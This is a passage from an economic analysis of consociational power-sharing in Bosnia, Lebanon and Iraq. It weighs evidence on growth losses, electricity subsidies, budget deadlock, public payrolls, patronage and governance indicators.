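Bosnia's economy grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, according to the national statistical agency, BHAS. Mondo's *Svjetska banka smanjila prognozu rasta BiH* (2026) reports that the World Bank expects 2.4 percent again in 2026, then 2.9 and 3.1 percent in the following two years. A shrinking population adds perhaps half a point to growth per head. If EU income per head grows by 1 to 1.5 percent a year, Bosnia's grows about 1.5 to 2 points faster and would take another 50 to 70 years to reach the EU average. A reform that raised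 this difference from 1.5 to 2 points would bring Bosnia to the EU average 17 years sooner.

The starting point of 36 percent of the EU average is uncertain because Bosnia last held a census in 2013. GDP of 58,171 million convertible marks (KM) and 17,099 KM per head imply a population of 3.4 million. If a tenth of those people live abroad, income per head is 40 percent of the EU average. Albania and North Macedonia have both held censuses since 2020 and found fewer residents than expected, which raised their measured income per head. Part of Bosnia's gap with them may therefore come from differences in population counts. Bosnia's statistical offices are also revising the whole GDP series from 2000 to 2025, according to BHAS's *Announcement of a Major Revision of Gross Domestic Product Data* (2026).

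Bosnia is closer to the EU average in living standards than in production. In 2024 its actual individual consumption, which covers what households buy and the services the state provides to them, was 42 percent of the EU average, while its GDP was 35 percent, according to BHAS. Money from abroad helps pay for the difference.

North Macedonia is probably the best of these comparisons. In the late 1980s, it and Bosnia both had incomes around two thirds of the Yugoslav average. North Macedonia had only a brief conflict, in 2001. The settlement that followed gave the Albanian minority a limited veto, but parliament has since managed to amend the constitution, including to change the country's name. Bosnia's 16 percent shortfall therefore reflects a far worse war, a more rigid settlement and possibly an overstated population. A very large cost of Dayton is hard to reconcile with a gap of only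 16 percent, unless bad luck also held North Macedonia back. It did have some setbacks, as Greece imposed a trade embargo in 1994–95, and Greek and later Bulgarian objections held up its EU membership.

### The 38 percent loss in the former Yugoslavia

*Ethnic Conflicts, Civil War and Economic Growth*, by Aleksandar Kešeljević, Stefan Nikolić and Rok Spruk, is the most ambitious estimate of the region's losses. Spruk also co-wrote the 57 percent estimate for Lebanon. The paper covers 78 regions of Bosnia, Croatia, North Macedonia, Serbia and Slovenia from 1950 to 2015 and compares each with a synthetic control built from regions abroad. The abstract gives 28 donor countries, but the data section lists 32, with 593 regions.

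On average, income per head was 38 percent below the counterfactual. The loss appears permanent in 89 percent of the regions, and capital cities lost about half as much as other places. The largest loss, 79 percent, was in the area around Kragujevac in Serbia, where income stagnated at $2,700 (in 2005 prices) while the counterfactual reached $13,000. When the counterfactual uses donors only from Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, the average loss rises to 46 percent.

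These losses are hard to attribute to war alone. Kragujevac, in Serbia, saw no ground fighting in the 1990s, and North Macedonia, where the estimated loss is 61 percent, stayed out of the Croatian and Bosnian wars. Both places lost the Yugoslav market and much of their socialist industry, and Serbia also went through United Nations sanctions and the NATO bombing of 1999. Kešeljević, Nikolić and Spruk date the shock from the late 1980s, so their estimate also includes the effects of the 1989 hyperinflation. Hardly any of the donor regions went through the end of communism, so the method counts most of the recession that followed it as war damage.

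Other choices bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The donors include Colombia and Turkey, which both fought long insurgencies, even though donors are supposed to be free of internal conflict. With the Mediterranean donors, the synthetic version of Herzegovina-Neretva, the Bosnian canton around Mostar, is 70 percent Ağrı and 20 percent Adıyaman, two poor provinces in eastern Turkey. If the Kurdish conflict slowed growth there, the canton's true loss is larger than the estimate.

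The end date matters most for assessing power-sharing. The series runs to 2015, twenty years after Dayton, so 20 of the 28 years in the average, counting from 1988, come after the war. If a Bosnian region fell behind in 2005 because the parties in Sarajevo could not agree on an investment law, the study's estimate would include that as a war loss.

Comparing the size of the income gap in 1995 with how quickly it closed can help separate the effects of the war from those of Dayton. Sarajevo had lost almost two thirds of its income by the end of the war, then climbed back towards its synthetic counterfactual. To close a gap of that size in twenty years, a city has to outgrow its counterfactual by about 5.5 percent a year. Dayton did not prevent this recovery, although Sarajevo is also where the new state institutions, embassies and aid agencies hired people.

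The regressions used to explain the losses can't isolate the effect of the settlement either. Kešeljević, Nikolić and Spruk attribute about a third of the decline to displacement and around 40 percent to ethnic division. But each regression includes a separate term for every republic, which absorbs anything that affected the whole republic equally, including its constitution. When all the explanations are included in the same regression, displacement remains statistically significant but the ethnic measures do not.

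### Bosnia against Croatia

Croatia had a war at the same time, but it ended without a comparable settlement. Croatia's army retook most of the territory that Serb forces held, and although minorities have reserved seats in parliament, they cannot veto its laws. If Dayton had done great damage, Bosnian regions should show larger lasting losses than Croatian ones. The study's appendix instead reports an average loss of 22 percent in Bosnia and 32 percent in Croatia.

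The individual regions fit that pattern. Zagreb lost about 40 percent by 1995 and recovered. Sarajevo fell further and also recovered. Herzegovina-Neretva lost 31 percent on average and was still 34 percent behind at the end. It includes Mostar, a notorious case of failed power-sharing, which held no local elections between 2008 and 2020 because the parties could not agree on the rules. Yet the gap was larger and grew faster in the region's Croatian counterpart, Slavonski Brod-Posavina, which lost 41 percent on average and ended 50 percent behind.

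Kešeljević, Nikolić and Spruk credit foreign aid for Bosnia's quicker recovery. That is plausible, and it would mean that aid hid some of the cost of Dayton.

A bigger problem is that the 22 percent does not fit the study's own dollar figures. The study also reports losses per head from four other statistical methods.

| Republic | Average loss in the appendix | Loss per head, range over four methods |
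|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 22% | $5,081–7,925 |
| Croatia | 32% | $5,350–6,215 |
| North Macedonia | 61% | $4,390–8,644 |
| Serbia | 66% | $6,573–9,355 |
| Slovenia | 3% | $1,128–2,403 |

If Bosnia lost $7,925 per head and this was 22 percent of its counterfactual income, its income without the war would have been $36,000 per head. Even the lowest of the four estimates implies $23,000. The same calculation for Croatia, a much richer republic, gives $17,000 to $19,000, so the Bosnian percentage or the dollar figures must be wrong.

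North Macedonia's figures allow a rough correction. Its largest dollar loss and its 61 percent loss together imply a counterfactual of about $14,200. If Bosnia would have done as well, a reasonable assumption for two republics that started level, its loss of $7,925 is 56 percent. Bosnia would then be well behind Croatia, and Dayton could have had a substantial cost in addition to that of a worse war. The correction would also make it easier to explain why North Macedonia is richer than Bosnia today. If Bosnia lost 22 percent and North Macedonia 61 percent, North Macedonia could be richer only if it had been on course to become more than twice as rich as Bosnia without the war. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the Croatian comparison is not good evidence for either side.

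### Contrasts inside Bosnia

Bosnia's two entities share a central state but have very different governments. Republika Srpska is centralised, while the Federation has ten cantons and a second layer of power-sharing between Bosniaks and Croats. If vetoes and duplicated offices are costly, the Federation should be poorer than Republika Srpska.

Republika Srpska, the centralised entity, has slightly lower output per head than the rest of Bosnia. It produced 18.7 billion KM in 2025, or 16,914 KM per head, according to ATV's *Rast BDP-a u 2025. godini dva odsto, kontinuirano povećanje ekonomske aktivnosti*. Subtracting this from the national total leaves about 17,190 KM per head for the Federation and Brčko together, which is less than 2 percent higher. Republika Srpska doesn't seem to be growing faster at the moment either. Its output rose by 2 percent in 2025, and the national figure of 2.4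 percent implies about 2.6 percent for the rest of the country.

Over a longer period the comparison favours Republika Srpska, which was clearly poorer than the Federation just after the war and has since caught up. But donors withheld most reconstruction money from it in the first years because its leaders obstructed the peace agreement, so some of the catching up was delayed rebuilding. Because the two entities are now nearly equal, the cantons are unlikely to have cost the Federation a great deal, unless the benefit of having Sarajevo has offset the loss. The comparison can't measure the cost of vetoes in the central state, because both entities are subject to them.

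Brčko, a district of roughly 80,000 people in the north, formally belongs to both entities but governs itself. It has one administration for all three peoples, and for its first decade an American supervisor could impose laws there. He used that power to merge the courts and schools and to speed up privatisation, and Brčko gained a reputation as the best-run place in Bosnia. Yet it accounts for only about 2 percent of the country's output, about the same as its share of the population. Perhaps good local government does little for income when the national market around it does not change. Brčko's results also reflect rule by an outsider as much as the absence of vetoes.

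### Iraq with and without oil

Iraq's total GDP fell by about a third in 2003 and rose by about half in 2004. Since then it has mostly followed oil production, which rose from around 2 million barrels a day in 2004 to more than 4.5 million in 2019. Geology, foreign oil companies and OPEC quotas explain most of the change in production. Muhasasa plays a smaller part, although disputes over control of the oil fields stalled a federal oil and gas law in 2007.

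Total growth is a weighted average of growth in the two parts of the economy:

$$g = s\,g_{\text{oil}} + (1-s)\,g_{\text{non-oil}},$$

where *s* is the share of oil in output. Suppose that share is one half, oil production rises by 25 percent and everything else shrinks by 8 percent. Total GDP then grows by 8.5 percent. Something like this happened in 2016, when Islamic State still held Mosul and the non-oil economy was shrinking, but new oil output pushed total growth to around a tenth or more. In 2023 the reverse happened. Production cuts and the closure of the pipeline through Turkey reduced oil output, and total GDP fell slightly while the rest of the economy grew.

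Real GDP also leaves out changes in the price of oil, since it values each barrel at constant prices. Crude fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to about $30 in early 2016, so Iraq's government was running out of money while real GDP was rising.

Non-oil output is a better measure, but it isn't independent of oil either. The state spends its oil revenue on salaries and construction, so shops and builders do well when the oil price is high, however badly the ministries work. A fair test would compare Iraq's non-oil output per head with that of a country that had similar oil income and a similar history of war, but no muhasasa. Libya is perhaps the closest, but it has had its own civil wars for much of the period. Synthetic control would also have to choose a mixture of countries that matched Iraq before 2003, when it was under United Nations sanctions, and that mixture would be a poor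 guide to Iraq's output after the sanctions ended.

The Kurdistan Region's growth relative to the rest of Iraq is weak evidence of what muhasasa costs. The region boomed in the decade after the invasion, but it also escaped most of the sectarian war of 2006–2008, so the boom is better evidence of the economic value of a decade of security. The region had governed itself since the early 1990s, which gave it a twelve-year head start, and it received a share of the federal budget. It also has a power-sharing system of its own. Two parties, the KDP and the PUK, fought a civil war over the region in the 1990s and now divide it between them. After the regional election of October 2024, they went more than a year without forming a new cabinet. Since 2014, disputes with Baghdad over oil and the budget have repeatedly left the region short of cash.

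### Inclusion and growth in Africa

Cross-country studies have the advantage of numbers, and one of them points against the idea that sharing power slows growth. Gaspart and Pecher (2018), in *Ethnic Inclusiveness of the Central State Government and Economic Growth*, studied 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from independence to 1999. For each country and year they take the number of politically relevant ethnic groups in the central government and divide it by the total number of such groups. Call this share $S$, let $A$ be 1 in an autocracy and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the logarithm of income per head. Their basic model is

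$$y_{it} = \rho\, y_{i,t-1} + \alpha_1 S_{it} + \alpha_2 S_{it}A_{it} + \alpha_3 A_{it} + \dots$$

The remaining terms are controls such as investment, war and oil, plus a fixed effect for each country and one for each year. In one version, the estimates are $\rho = 0.887$, $\alpha_1 = 0.0578$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.0484$.

Suppose a country has four groups and its government expands from two of them to three, so that $S$ rises by a quarter. In a democracy the long-run effect on income is

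$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.0578}{1-0.887} \approx 0.13,$$

or about 13 percent. In an autocracy it is only about 2 percent. Gaspart and Pecher reason that a broader government provides public goods to more people, but that where institutions are weak an extra partner in the bargaining costs about as much as it brings. Their bar for democracy is low, and countries with elections as flawed as Lebanon's or Iraq's would probably clear it. They also cite a worldwide study by Birnir and Waguespack that found a similar benefit in democracies.

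Causation could still run the other way, since a government may include more groups when the economy is doing well and there is more to hand out. Gaspart and Pecher say they are cautious about cause and effect. They try to address the problem by using past values of the variables as instruments, or stand-ins that current growth cannot have influenced. But they use more than 800 instruments for 41 countries. The standard check on the instruments gives a perfect score, which is a sign that the check has stopped working because there are so many of them. The 13 percent figure comes from a simpler method that compares each country with itself over time and does not address reverse causation.

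### Are inclusion and freezing separate effects?

Inclusion means who sits in government in a given year, and freezing means that this cannot change. The African estimate depends mainly on countries where the makeup of government did change. The share of groups in government moved at least once in 24 of the 41 countries. In Cameroon, Senegal and Tanzania it never moved, so the country fixed effects absorb nearly all the information they could have provided about inclusion. The same would be true of Bosnia since Dayton. Gaspart and Pecher therefore measured the effect of inclusion that governments could still adjust.

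Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq already include nearly all their large groups in government, so any gain from inclusion came early, and further reform would have to preserve that gain. The freeze may even have some benefits, such as reassuring investors who would otherwise fear that the next government will scrap the rules.

To isolate the cost of freezing a settlement, a researcher would need to compare countries that have equally broad governments but differ in whether they can revise their settlements. South Africa is one candidate, because its interim constitution guaranteed the larger minority parties cabinet seats only until 1999. Few similar cases exist, and groups that agree to an expiry date probably had less to fear from one another to begin with.

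Both effects could be real and still be hard to detect. Suppose that inclusion raises income by 13 percent once, and that the freeze lowers growth from 3 percent a year to 2.5. No study has measured that half-point loss, but at that rate the freeze would cancel the gain from inclusion in about 25 years. After 50 years, income would be about 11 percent lower than without the settlement, yet a study that averaged over the full period would find no effect.

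## Measuring what the state can and cannot do

Average income can hide a loss that builds up slowly, so it helps to look directly at state capacity, which is a state's ability to tax, decide, administer and deliver services. Failures are easy to find in all three countries: Lebanon's power company supplied about four hours of electricity a day last July, Bosnia forfeited EU money by missing deadlines, and Iraq's public payroll has roughly quadrupled since 2003. Oil prices, war and older habits explain a good part of each case, so it is harder to tell how much comes from frozen power-sharing.

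### Inputs, decisions and results

Inputs, such as staff, ministries and governments, are the easiest to count, but a long payroll can mean either patronage or good service. In 2015 the World Bank found that Lebanon's public wage bill was not excessive compared with similar countries, yet 70 percent of civil service posts were vacant. *Taif and the Lebanese State* (Salloukh 2019) cites figures that help explain how both can be true. In 2011 the central government employed about 102,000 soldiers and police and 27,000 teachers, but fewer than 16,000 people in the civil administration.

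Researchers can measure a state's ability to make decisions by counting the months it goes without a government, the budgets it passes on time and the laws blocked by veto. Lebanon has had no president for about 61 of the 259 months since Syrian troops left in April 2005, almost a quarter of the time. But a long deadlock does not always stop a state from working. Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its 2010 election, longer than Bosnia took after 2018, but its schools and hospitals ran as usual.

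Blocked laws are harder to count, since many never reach a vote. In Iraq the count would be close to zero, because ministers and communities hold no formal veto in cabinet. Yet Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, describes parties there choosing weak compromise prime ministers who can't threaten any of them. A parliament can also pass many laws while neglecting what voters care about. Only 9 percent of the laws that Lebanon's parliament passed between 2009 and 2017 dealt with social and economic concerns, which 58 percent of citizens named as their main worry.

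Results, such as hours of electricity, tax collected, investment carried out or days to get a permit, are the measures closest to what people want from a state, but they are also affected by the most factors. The table gives the newest figures available for each kind of measure, though some are several years old and few are strictly comparable.

| Measure | Bosnia | Lebanon | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
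| Governments above the municipal level | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Public payroll | About 80,000 in public companies alone (2019) | 310,000–325,000, probably including retirees (2019) | About 4 million (2023 budget) |
| Longest wait from election to government since 2018 | 14 months (2018–19) | Almost 33 months (2022–25) | 12 months (2021–22) |
| Recent years with no budget | 2021 | 2021, 2023 | 2020, 2022 |
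| State revenue | Around 40 percent of GDP | $6 billion planned for 2026, 82 percent of it from taxes | About nine tenths from oil |
| State electricity | Round the clock | About 4 hours a day (July 2026) | About half of peak summer demand (2025) |
| Days to register a company (2019) | 80 | 15 | 27 |

The figure for Bosnia's public companies comes from Tanaka (2020), in *Power Sharing and Patronage Ethnic Politics*. The Lebanese payroll figure comes from Salloukh (2023), in *The State of Consociationalism in Lebanon*, and the planned revenue figure is from Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank. The last row comes from the World Bank's *Doing Business* survey, which the Bank scrapped in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries.

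None of the three states does badly on every measure. Bosnia has the most governments, but it supplies electricity reliably and collects a lot of tax. Registering a company took about 80 days in Sarajevo, compared with about a week in Serbia. In Lebanon it took 15 days, though the state cannot supply companies with power.

### Lebanon's electricity company

Électricité du Liban (EdL), the state power company, began losing large sums in 1981, during the civil war. Between 1992 and 2013, government transfers to EdL averaged 2.3 percent of GDP a year. The World Bank calculated that these transfers, plus interest on the money borrowed to pay for them, totaled 55.4 percent of 2013 GDP, or almost 40 percent of the public debt.

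If the transfer in year $t$ was a share $\tau_t$ of that year's GDP, and both the interest rate $r$ and the growth of GDP in money terms $g$ were constant, the total as a share of 2013 GDP would be

$$\sum_{t=1992}^{2013}\tau_t\left(\frac{1+r}{1+g}\right)^{2013-t}.$$

When $r$ equals $g$, this is the sum of the yearly shares, 22 × 2.3, or about 51 percent. The Bank's total of 55 percent is only a little higher, so the old transfers, with interest, grew at about the same rate as the economy. This debt built up over 22 years, so it is not comparable with estimates of income lost each year.

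Much of the money bought fuel for electricity that people used, so not all of it was wasted. The waste came from theft, unbilled power, badly maintained plants and investment in the wrong places. In the early 1990s planners chose seven sites for power stations because, according to an author quoted by the Bank, each community insisted on having its own. The government then began building two plants that were hard to justify, in Tyre and Baalbek. This is about the most direct evidence available linking sectarian shares to waste. Households and firms also paid private generator owners about $1.7 billion a year, or 4 percent of GDP, for power during blackouts.

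Oil explains much of the growth in the transfers. From 1996 the government froze EdL's tariff at a level based on an oil price of $23 a barrel. The Bank's averages imply that transfers rose from about 1.1 percent of GDP a year in 1992–2005 to 4.4 percent in 2006–2013. Between the same periods, the average price of oil rose almost as steeply, from about $24 to $88.

Jordan had a similar shock and dealt with it much faster. When supplies of Egyptian gas failed in 2011, its state power company began losing around 5 percent of GDP a year. The government raised tariffs, and the losses had largely ended by 2015. Lebanon kept its tariff frozen until late 2022, even though over half the households in a World Bank survey had said they would pay double for round-the-clock supply. Oil contributed a lot to the size of Lebanon's losses, but the power-sharing settlement probably helps explain why they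 lasted so long.

The transfers have stopped. EdL's tariffs are above its production costs, according to Credit Libanais, and the 2026 budget contains no advance to the company. Measuring transfers therefore no longer reveals a problem, even though supply is far worse than in 2015, when Beirut had power for about 21 hours a day and poor regions for 11 or 12. Libnanews' *Electricity in Lebanon* (2026) reports seven to nine hours a day in February 2026 and about four in July, with nearly 1,000 megawatts of capacity missing. In August some areas were down to two hours, according to Libnanews' *Liban : le courant d’État s’effondre, les générateurs flambent* (2026). The National's *Lebanon cuts electricity to public institutions over unpaid bills* (2026) reports that EdL cut off public institutions in November because they had not paid their bills.

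Much of the cost has moved from the budget to households. Libnanews calculated that a family that bought 300 kilowatt-hours from a generator on a 10-ampere subscription paid about $169 in August at the official rate. But the drop during 2026 is poor evidence about power-sharing, because Lebanon had been at war since March and EdL was paying close to $1,500 a tonne for diesel after budgeting for $680.

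### Twelve years without a Lebanese budget

The World Bank reported in 2015 that Lebanon's parliament had not passed a budget since the one for 2005. When there is no new budget, the law's one-twelfth rule lets the government spend a twelfth of the last approved budget each month. The rule can bridge a few weeks, but over a decade of rising prices it left ministers short of money, so they used treasury advances and special laws. The parties then quarrelled over whether the extra spending had been legal, which blocked the next budgets.

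Wages, interest and EdL, the state electricity company, took more than four fifths of Lebanon's public spending in 2006–2013. Public investment had averaged about 1.5 percent of GDP since 2000, well below the level in comparable countries. The Bank blames the sharp fall in investment on the lack of both spare money and a budget.

In October 2017 Lebanon's parliament passed its first budget in twelve years (Kassoua, *Lebanon's parliament approves country's first budget since 2005*). The record since then is mixed. Parliament passed the 2019 budget in July 2019 and the 2022 budget in September 2022, when most of the money was already spent. It passed none for 2021 or 2023, and the government issued the 2025 budget by decree.

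Lebanon's 2026 budget passed on 29 January, two days before the deadline, by 59 votes to 34 with 11 abstentions, according to L'Orient Today's *Despite civil servant protests parliament passes 2026 budget* (2026). On paper it balances at about $6 billion, but this leaves out treasury advances, according to the regulatory news service RegFollower (2026). Just before the 2019 collapse, the state was spending roughly $17 billion a year at the official exchange rate. L'Orient Today's *Cabinet adopts 2026 budget bill* describes the draft as an adjustment that postponed the major reforms. 2026 would rank among Lebanon's best years in two decades if measured by whether the budget passed on time, even though the state is doing much less than it did when it had no budget.

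### Bosnia's fourteen governments and its EU money

Bosnia's 14 governments are those of the central state, the two entities, the ten cantons and Brčko. Tanaka counts 143 municipalities below them. The line between the entities split the municipality of Drvar, leaving 7,036 people on one side and 79 on the other in East Drvar, which has its own town office. In some mixed towns, two schools share a building but have separate principals and teachers. Such examples are too few to support Tanaka's conclusion that Dayton in effect doubled the number of public jobs. The number of governments is also not unusual for Bosnia's population, since it has about one for every 240,000 people and Switzerland has one for every 340,000.

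Bosnia has trouble acting when all its governments have to agree. In 2024 the EU created a €6 billion fund of grants and cheap loans for six countries in the Western Balkans, with about €1.085 billion for Bosnia. Each country first had to submit a list of reforms. Bosnia's list needed the consent of the central state, the entities, the cantons and Brčko, and the country repeatedly missed deadlines. In July 2025 the European Commission cut Bosnia's allocation by a tenth, or about €108 million. Bosnia submitted its list that September, almost a year after the Commission had approved those of the other five.

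These sums are smaller than the headlines suggested. Bosnia's GDP is just under €30 billion, so the cut comes to about 0.4 percent of one year's output. At an interest rate of 5 percent, receiving the remaining €977 million a year late costs at most another €49 million, and less in practice because most of it is loans. Bosnia had also lost about €45 million in 2013, when the Commission withheld it after party leaders failed to agree on how to carry out the European Court's ruling on the presidency. Together, the forfeited grants and loans are a small part of what Bosnia could have lost from deadlock. The reforms on the list may matter more, but nobody has a good estimate of how much they would add to income.

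Deadlock of this kind also occurs without Dayton's vetoes. Kosovo put part of its share of the same fund at risk in 2025, when its parliament failed for months to elect a speaker, mainly because of a dispute among the Albanian parties. Bosnia's rules make long delays possible, but party leaders decide whether to delay. Bosnia formed a central government within four months of the 2022 election, under the same rules that had allowed a 14-month wait after the previous one.

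Bosnia has also built at least one strong institution since the war. Tanaka notes that the central state relied on contributions from the entities before 2006. Since then it has had a value added tax, which a single central agency collects across the country. The agency shows that Bosnia's institutions can run such a system once it exists, but it is weaker evidence that they could have agreed on one by themselves, because the High Representative and the EU pushed hard for it.

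### Iraq's payroll

Iraq had about one million public employees around the time of the invasion, and the 2023 budget provided for about four million. Critics of muhasasa often cite this growth, but population growth explains part of it. The population rose from about 26 million to about 46 million, which at the old ratio would have brought the payroll to nearly 1.8 million. The starting figure also leaves out several hundred thousand soldiers, because the occupation authorities dissolved the army in 2003. After a sectarian war and the war against Islamic State, the security forces had around 1.4 million people.

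$$4.0 - 1.4 - 1.8 = 0.8$$

This very rough arithmetic leaves about 800,000 civilian jobs to explain. That is still a lot, but muhasasa explains only some of them, because oil money and public demand also add government jobs. Kuwait employs most of its working citizens in government without dividing ministries by sect, and Iraqi governments hired or promised to hire large numbers of people in response to the 2019 protests.

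The payroll also can't show who gets the jobs, and the evidence against muhasasa is stronger on that question. Clingendael describes a points system under which parties share out posts within each community. According to its *Practical tools used by elites to appropriate society state relations*, Lebanese and Iraqi parties keep their followers mainly by giving them public jobs in return for loyalty and by running their own services alongside the state's.

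The most important posts are often just below the minister. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes how Nuri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006 to 2014, filled senior civil service posts known as special grades with his own people, and the other parties then did the same. A minister may leave after a year, but an official in one of these posts can go on steering contracts for the party. Dodge (2023), in *Iraq, consociationalism and the incoherence of the state*, argues that the settlement moved power within the bureaucracy from the civil service to the parties. A count of employees would miss that shift, because replacing an engineer with a loyalist doesn't change the total.

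### Do ethnic parties hire more?

If power-sharing feeds patronage, public hiring should depend on which party is in charge. Tanaka tested this on public companies in Bosnia's Federation between 2010 and 2018. In the basic model, the number of employees $E$ in company $i$, in town $m$ and year $t$, is

$$\ln E_{imt} = \alpha_i + \beta D_{mt} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{imt}.$$

Here $D$ is 1 when the mayor belongs to an ethnic party and 0 when the mayor's party is multiethnic or non-ethnic, and $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_t$ are fixed effects for each company and each year. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.057, or about 6 percent more staff under an ethnic party, but its standard error of 0.049 is too large to distinguish the estimate from zero.

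Tanaka reports that, after power changed hands, staff numbers rose by about 10 percent in towns where the winning ethnic party also ran the canton, which controls much of a town's money. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

The 10 percent is probably too high as well, because it is the extra effect of holding both levels of government. Where an ethnic party won the town without the canton, staff numbers fell by about 5 percent. Adding the coefficients gives a net rise of about 6 percent for a party that held both. If all 80,000 of the country's public company employees worked in such towns, that would be about 5,000 jobs.

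Patronage could still be much larger than this, because the data can't show whether a new director replaced staff with party members. Tanaka collects examples of favouritism from local magazines and other reports. In one canton in 1999, all 510 government employees had got their jobs through party connections, and none had sat the required examination. For seven years, the state post and telephone company gave 90 percent of its contracts to the same 20 firms, run by officials of the ruling Bosniak party or their relatives.

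Every town in the data is governed under Dayton, which is the larger limitation for studying the effect of its rules. Tanaka compares parties with one another but has no towns under different rules for comparison. If Dayton encouraged all parties equally to hire loyalists, the method would show no effect.

Comparisons across countries support the same conclusion as Tanaka's examples but have a similar gap. Agarin and McCullogh (2022) note that studies of Bosnia, Macedonia, Lebanon, Northern Ireland and South Tyrol often trace patronage to rules that represent people by identity. South Tyrol is among the richest provinces in Italy, so such patronage is compatible with good public services. Clingendael, comparing Lebanon and Iraq, suggests that both may have traded "a vast undersupply of public goods" for peace, and doubts that they got much peace in return. But its comparison includes no similar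 country without power-sharing against which to measure the undersupply.

Spending records show how little Lebanon's government invested. Salloukh finds that of the $195 billion it spent between 1993 and 2017, 7.8 percent went to capital projects, compared with 32 percent to public wages and 37 percent to interest. The interest partly reflects the cost of rebuilding after the war and defending the exchange rate, so not all of it can be blamed on the power-sharing settlement.

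### Bad rules or captured states?

Many critics of Lebanese and Iraqi politicians would blame the leaders rather than power-sharing. They would argue that armed and wealthy leaders took over weak states and would have looted them under any constitution. A good deal of evidence supports this. The Iraqi law that created the special grades dates from 1966, long before muhasasa. EdL's losses began before Taif. Bosnia's nationalist parties ran smuggling networks and black markets during the war and kept their grip on the economy afterwards. *Where is the ‘state’ in Iraq and Lebanon?* (2021) argues that much of the power of both states lies outside their formal institutions, and a new constitution might not affect it.

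Leaders have also gone further than the rules required. Since Taif, Lebanon's constitution has limited sectarian quotas to the highest grade of the civil service, but as Salloukh points out, the parties extended them across the whole public sector. Iraq's constitution doesn't require muhasasa.

Salloukh thinks leaders and rules can't be neatly separated. He argues that under French rule Lebanon's elite presented a varied society as a set of solid sects, and used power-sharing to justify dividing the new state among themselves. The rules they chose then protected them by giving them a claim to office whatever their record. If he is right, a study that holds elite capture constant will understate the harm the rules do, because elite capture is one of the ways they do it.

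Lebanon offers a rough test because its power-sharing was weaker between 1958 and 1970, when Fouad Chehab and his successor relied more on the army and a professional civil service and less on the sectarian leaders. Salloukh says that the state could grow because the two presidents suspended consociation. Society and most of its leading families had not changed, which is evidence that the power-sharing rules had held the state back. But the economy was also booming, and a president with the army's support might have built institutions under many constitutions.

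The older European consociations suggest that it matters whether a state has a working bureaucracy before its parties agree to share power. Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria did, so their parties divided control of a state that already functioned. Lebanon's parties shared out the offices while the state was still taking shape. This would explain why Belgium could go 541 days without a new government with little disruption, while a similar gap in Lebanon leaves nobody able to approve a power station.

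Four European countries are too few to settle the question, though. They were also richer, and only Austria adopted power-sharing after violent conflict. Either difference could explain why they did better. Iraq is harder for the theory to explain. It had a large and fairly capable bureaucracy long before 2003, so it should have done better than Lebanon if building a state in advance were enough protection. But sanctions, looting and the mass dismissal of members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party had badly weakened that bureaucracy by the time the parties divided it, so the state's condition when the parties made the bargain may matter more than its age.

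On the present evidence, power-sharing rules probably do much more harm where the civil service is too weak to resist the parties than where it is strong. That makes both sides of the dispute partly right, and it suggests that some repairs are possible without a new constitution. Lebanon is trying one such repair, an electricity regulator that a 2002 law provided for but that came into being only after Nawaf Salam's government took office. The IMF (2025) noted progress on it and on a similar body for telecommunications. The sectarian shares of power have not changed. If the regulator licenses new plants and the hours of supply recover over the next few years, it will be harder to blame the power-sharing rules for the decades in which supply did not recover.

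## Reading the governance indicators

Hours of electricity and public payrolls are hard to compare across many countries, so most cross-country research uses governance indicators, which turn the opinions of experts, firms and households into scores. Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq all score poorly. The scores are precise enough to show that people see much more corruption in Lebanon than in Jordan, but they are weak evidence about the cause, partly because some experts mark a country down for deadlock itself.

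### How the main indicators work

| Indicator | Whose opinions | Method of combining them | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) | Experts, firms and households, through 35 existing sources | Weighted average for each of six dimensions | 90 percent interval |
| Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), from the campaign group Transparency International | Experts and business people, through 13 existing sources | Simple average | Standard error and confidence interval |
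| Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI), from a German foundation | One expert writes and scores each country report, and another reviews it | Averages of question scores, after a comparison across regions | None |
| Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), run from the University of Gothenburg | Usually at least five experts per question | Statistical model that adjusts for strict and lenient experts | 68 percent interval |

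The World Bank changed the method of the WGI in December 2025. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe the new version. They take more than 400 questions, rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1, and average the questions that come from the same source and concern the same dimension. They then treat each source as a noisy signal of the true quality of government. For country $c$, source $k$ and year $t$, the model is

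$$y_{ckt}=\alpha_k+\beta_k\,(g_{ct}+\varepsilon_{ckt}),$$

where $g$ is the true quality, $\varepsilon$ is an error with variance $\sigma_k^2$, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ put the sources on a common scale. Most countries end up between −2.5 and 2.5, with the long-run world average at zero. Sources with smaller errors get more weight. The standard error of a country's score is

$$\left(1+\sum_k \sigma_k^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

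If every source has an error variance of 0.5, the standard error is 0.58 with one source, 0.30 with five and 0.23 with nine. A typical score is based on about nine sources, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. With nine sources, a 90 percent interval extends 1.64 standard errors, or about 0.38, in each direction.

The World Bank advises users to ignore a difference between two scores if their intervals overlap. That is a little too strict. With a standard error of 0.23, two scores have to be 0.75 apart before the intervals separate, but a direct test of the difference, assuming independent errors, needs only

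$$1.64\times\sqrt{2}\times 0.23\approx 0.53.$$

Even on the stricter rule, about 60 percent of country pairs differ significantly in 2024. Significant changes over time are much rarer. Jiang and colleagues find that between 2004 and 2024 about 7 percent of scores rose significantly and about 6 percent fell significantly. A flat score over twenty years is therefore normal and does not show that a country's institutions are frozen.

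Ranks are less reliable than scores. Byblos Bank's *Lebanon ranks 140th globally, 11th in Arab world in government effectiveness* reports that in 2017 Lebanon's score improved on four of the six dimensions but its rank on only three. A country can improve and still lose places if others improve faster. Countries in the middle of the table also have similar scores, so the margin of error spans many places. If about 210 countries are scored and their scores follow a normal curve, a margin of 0.38 means that Lebanon's true position could have been from about 110th to 166th.

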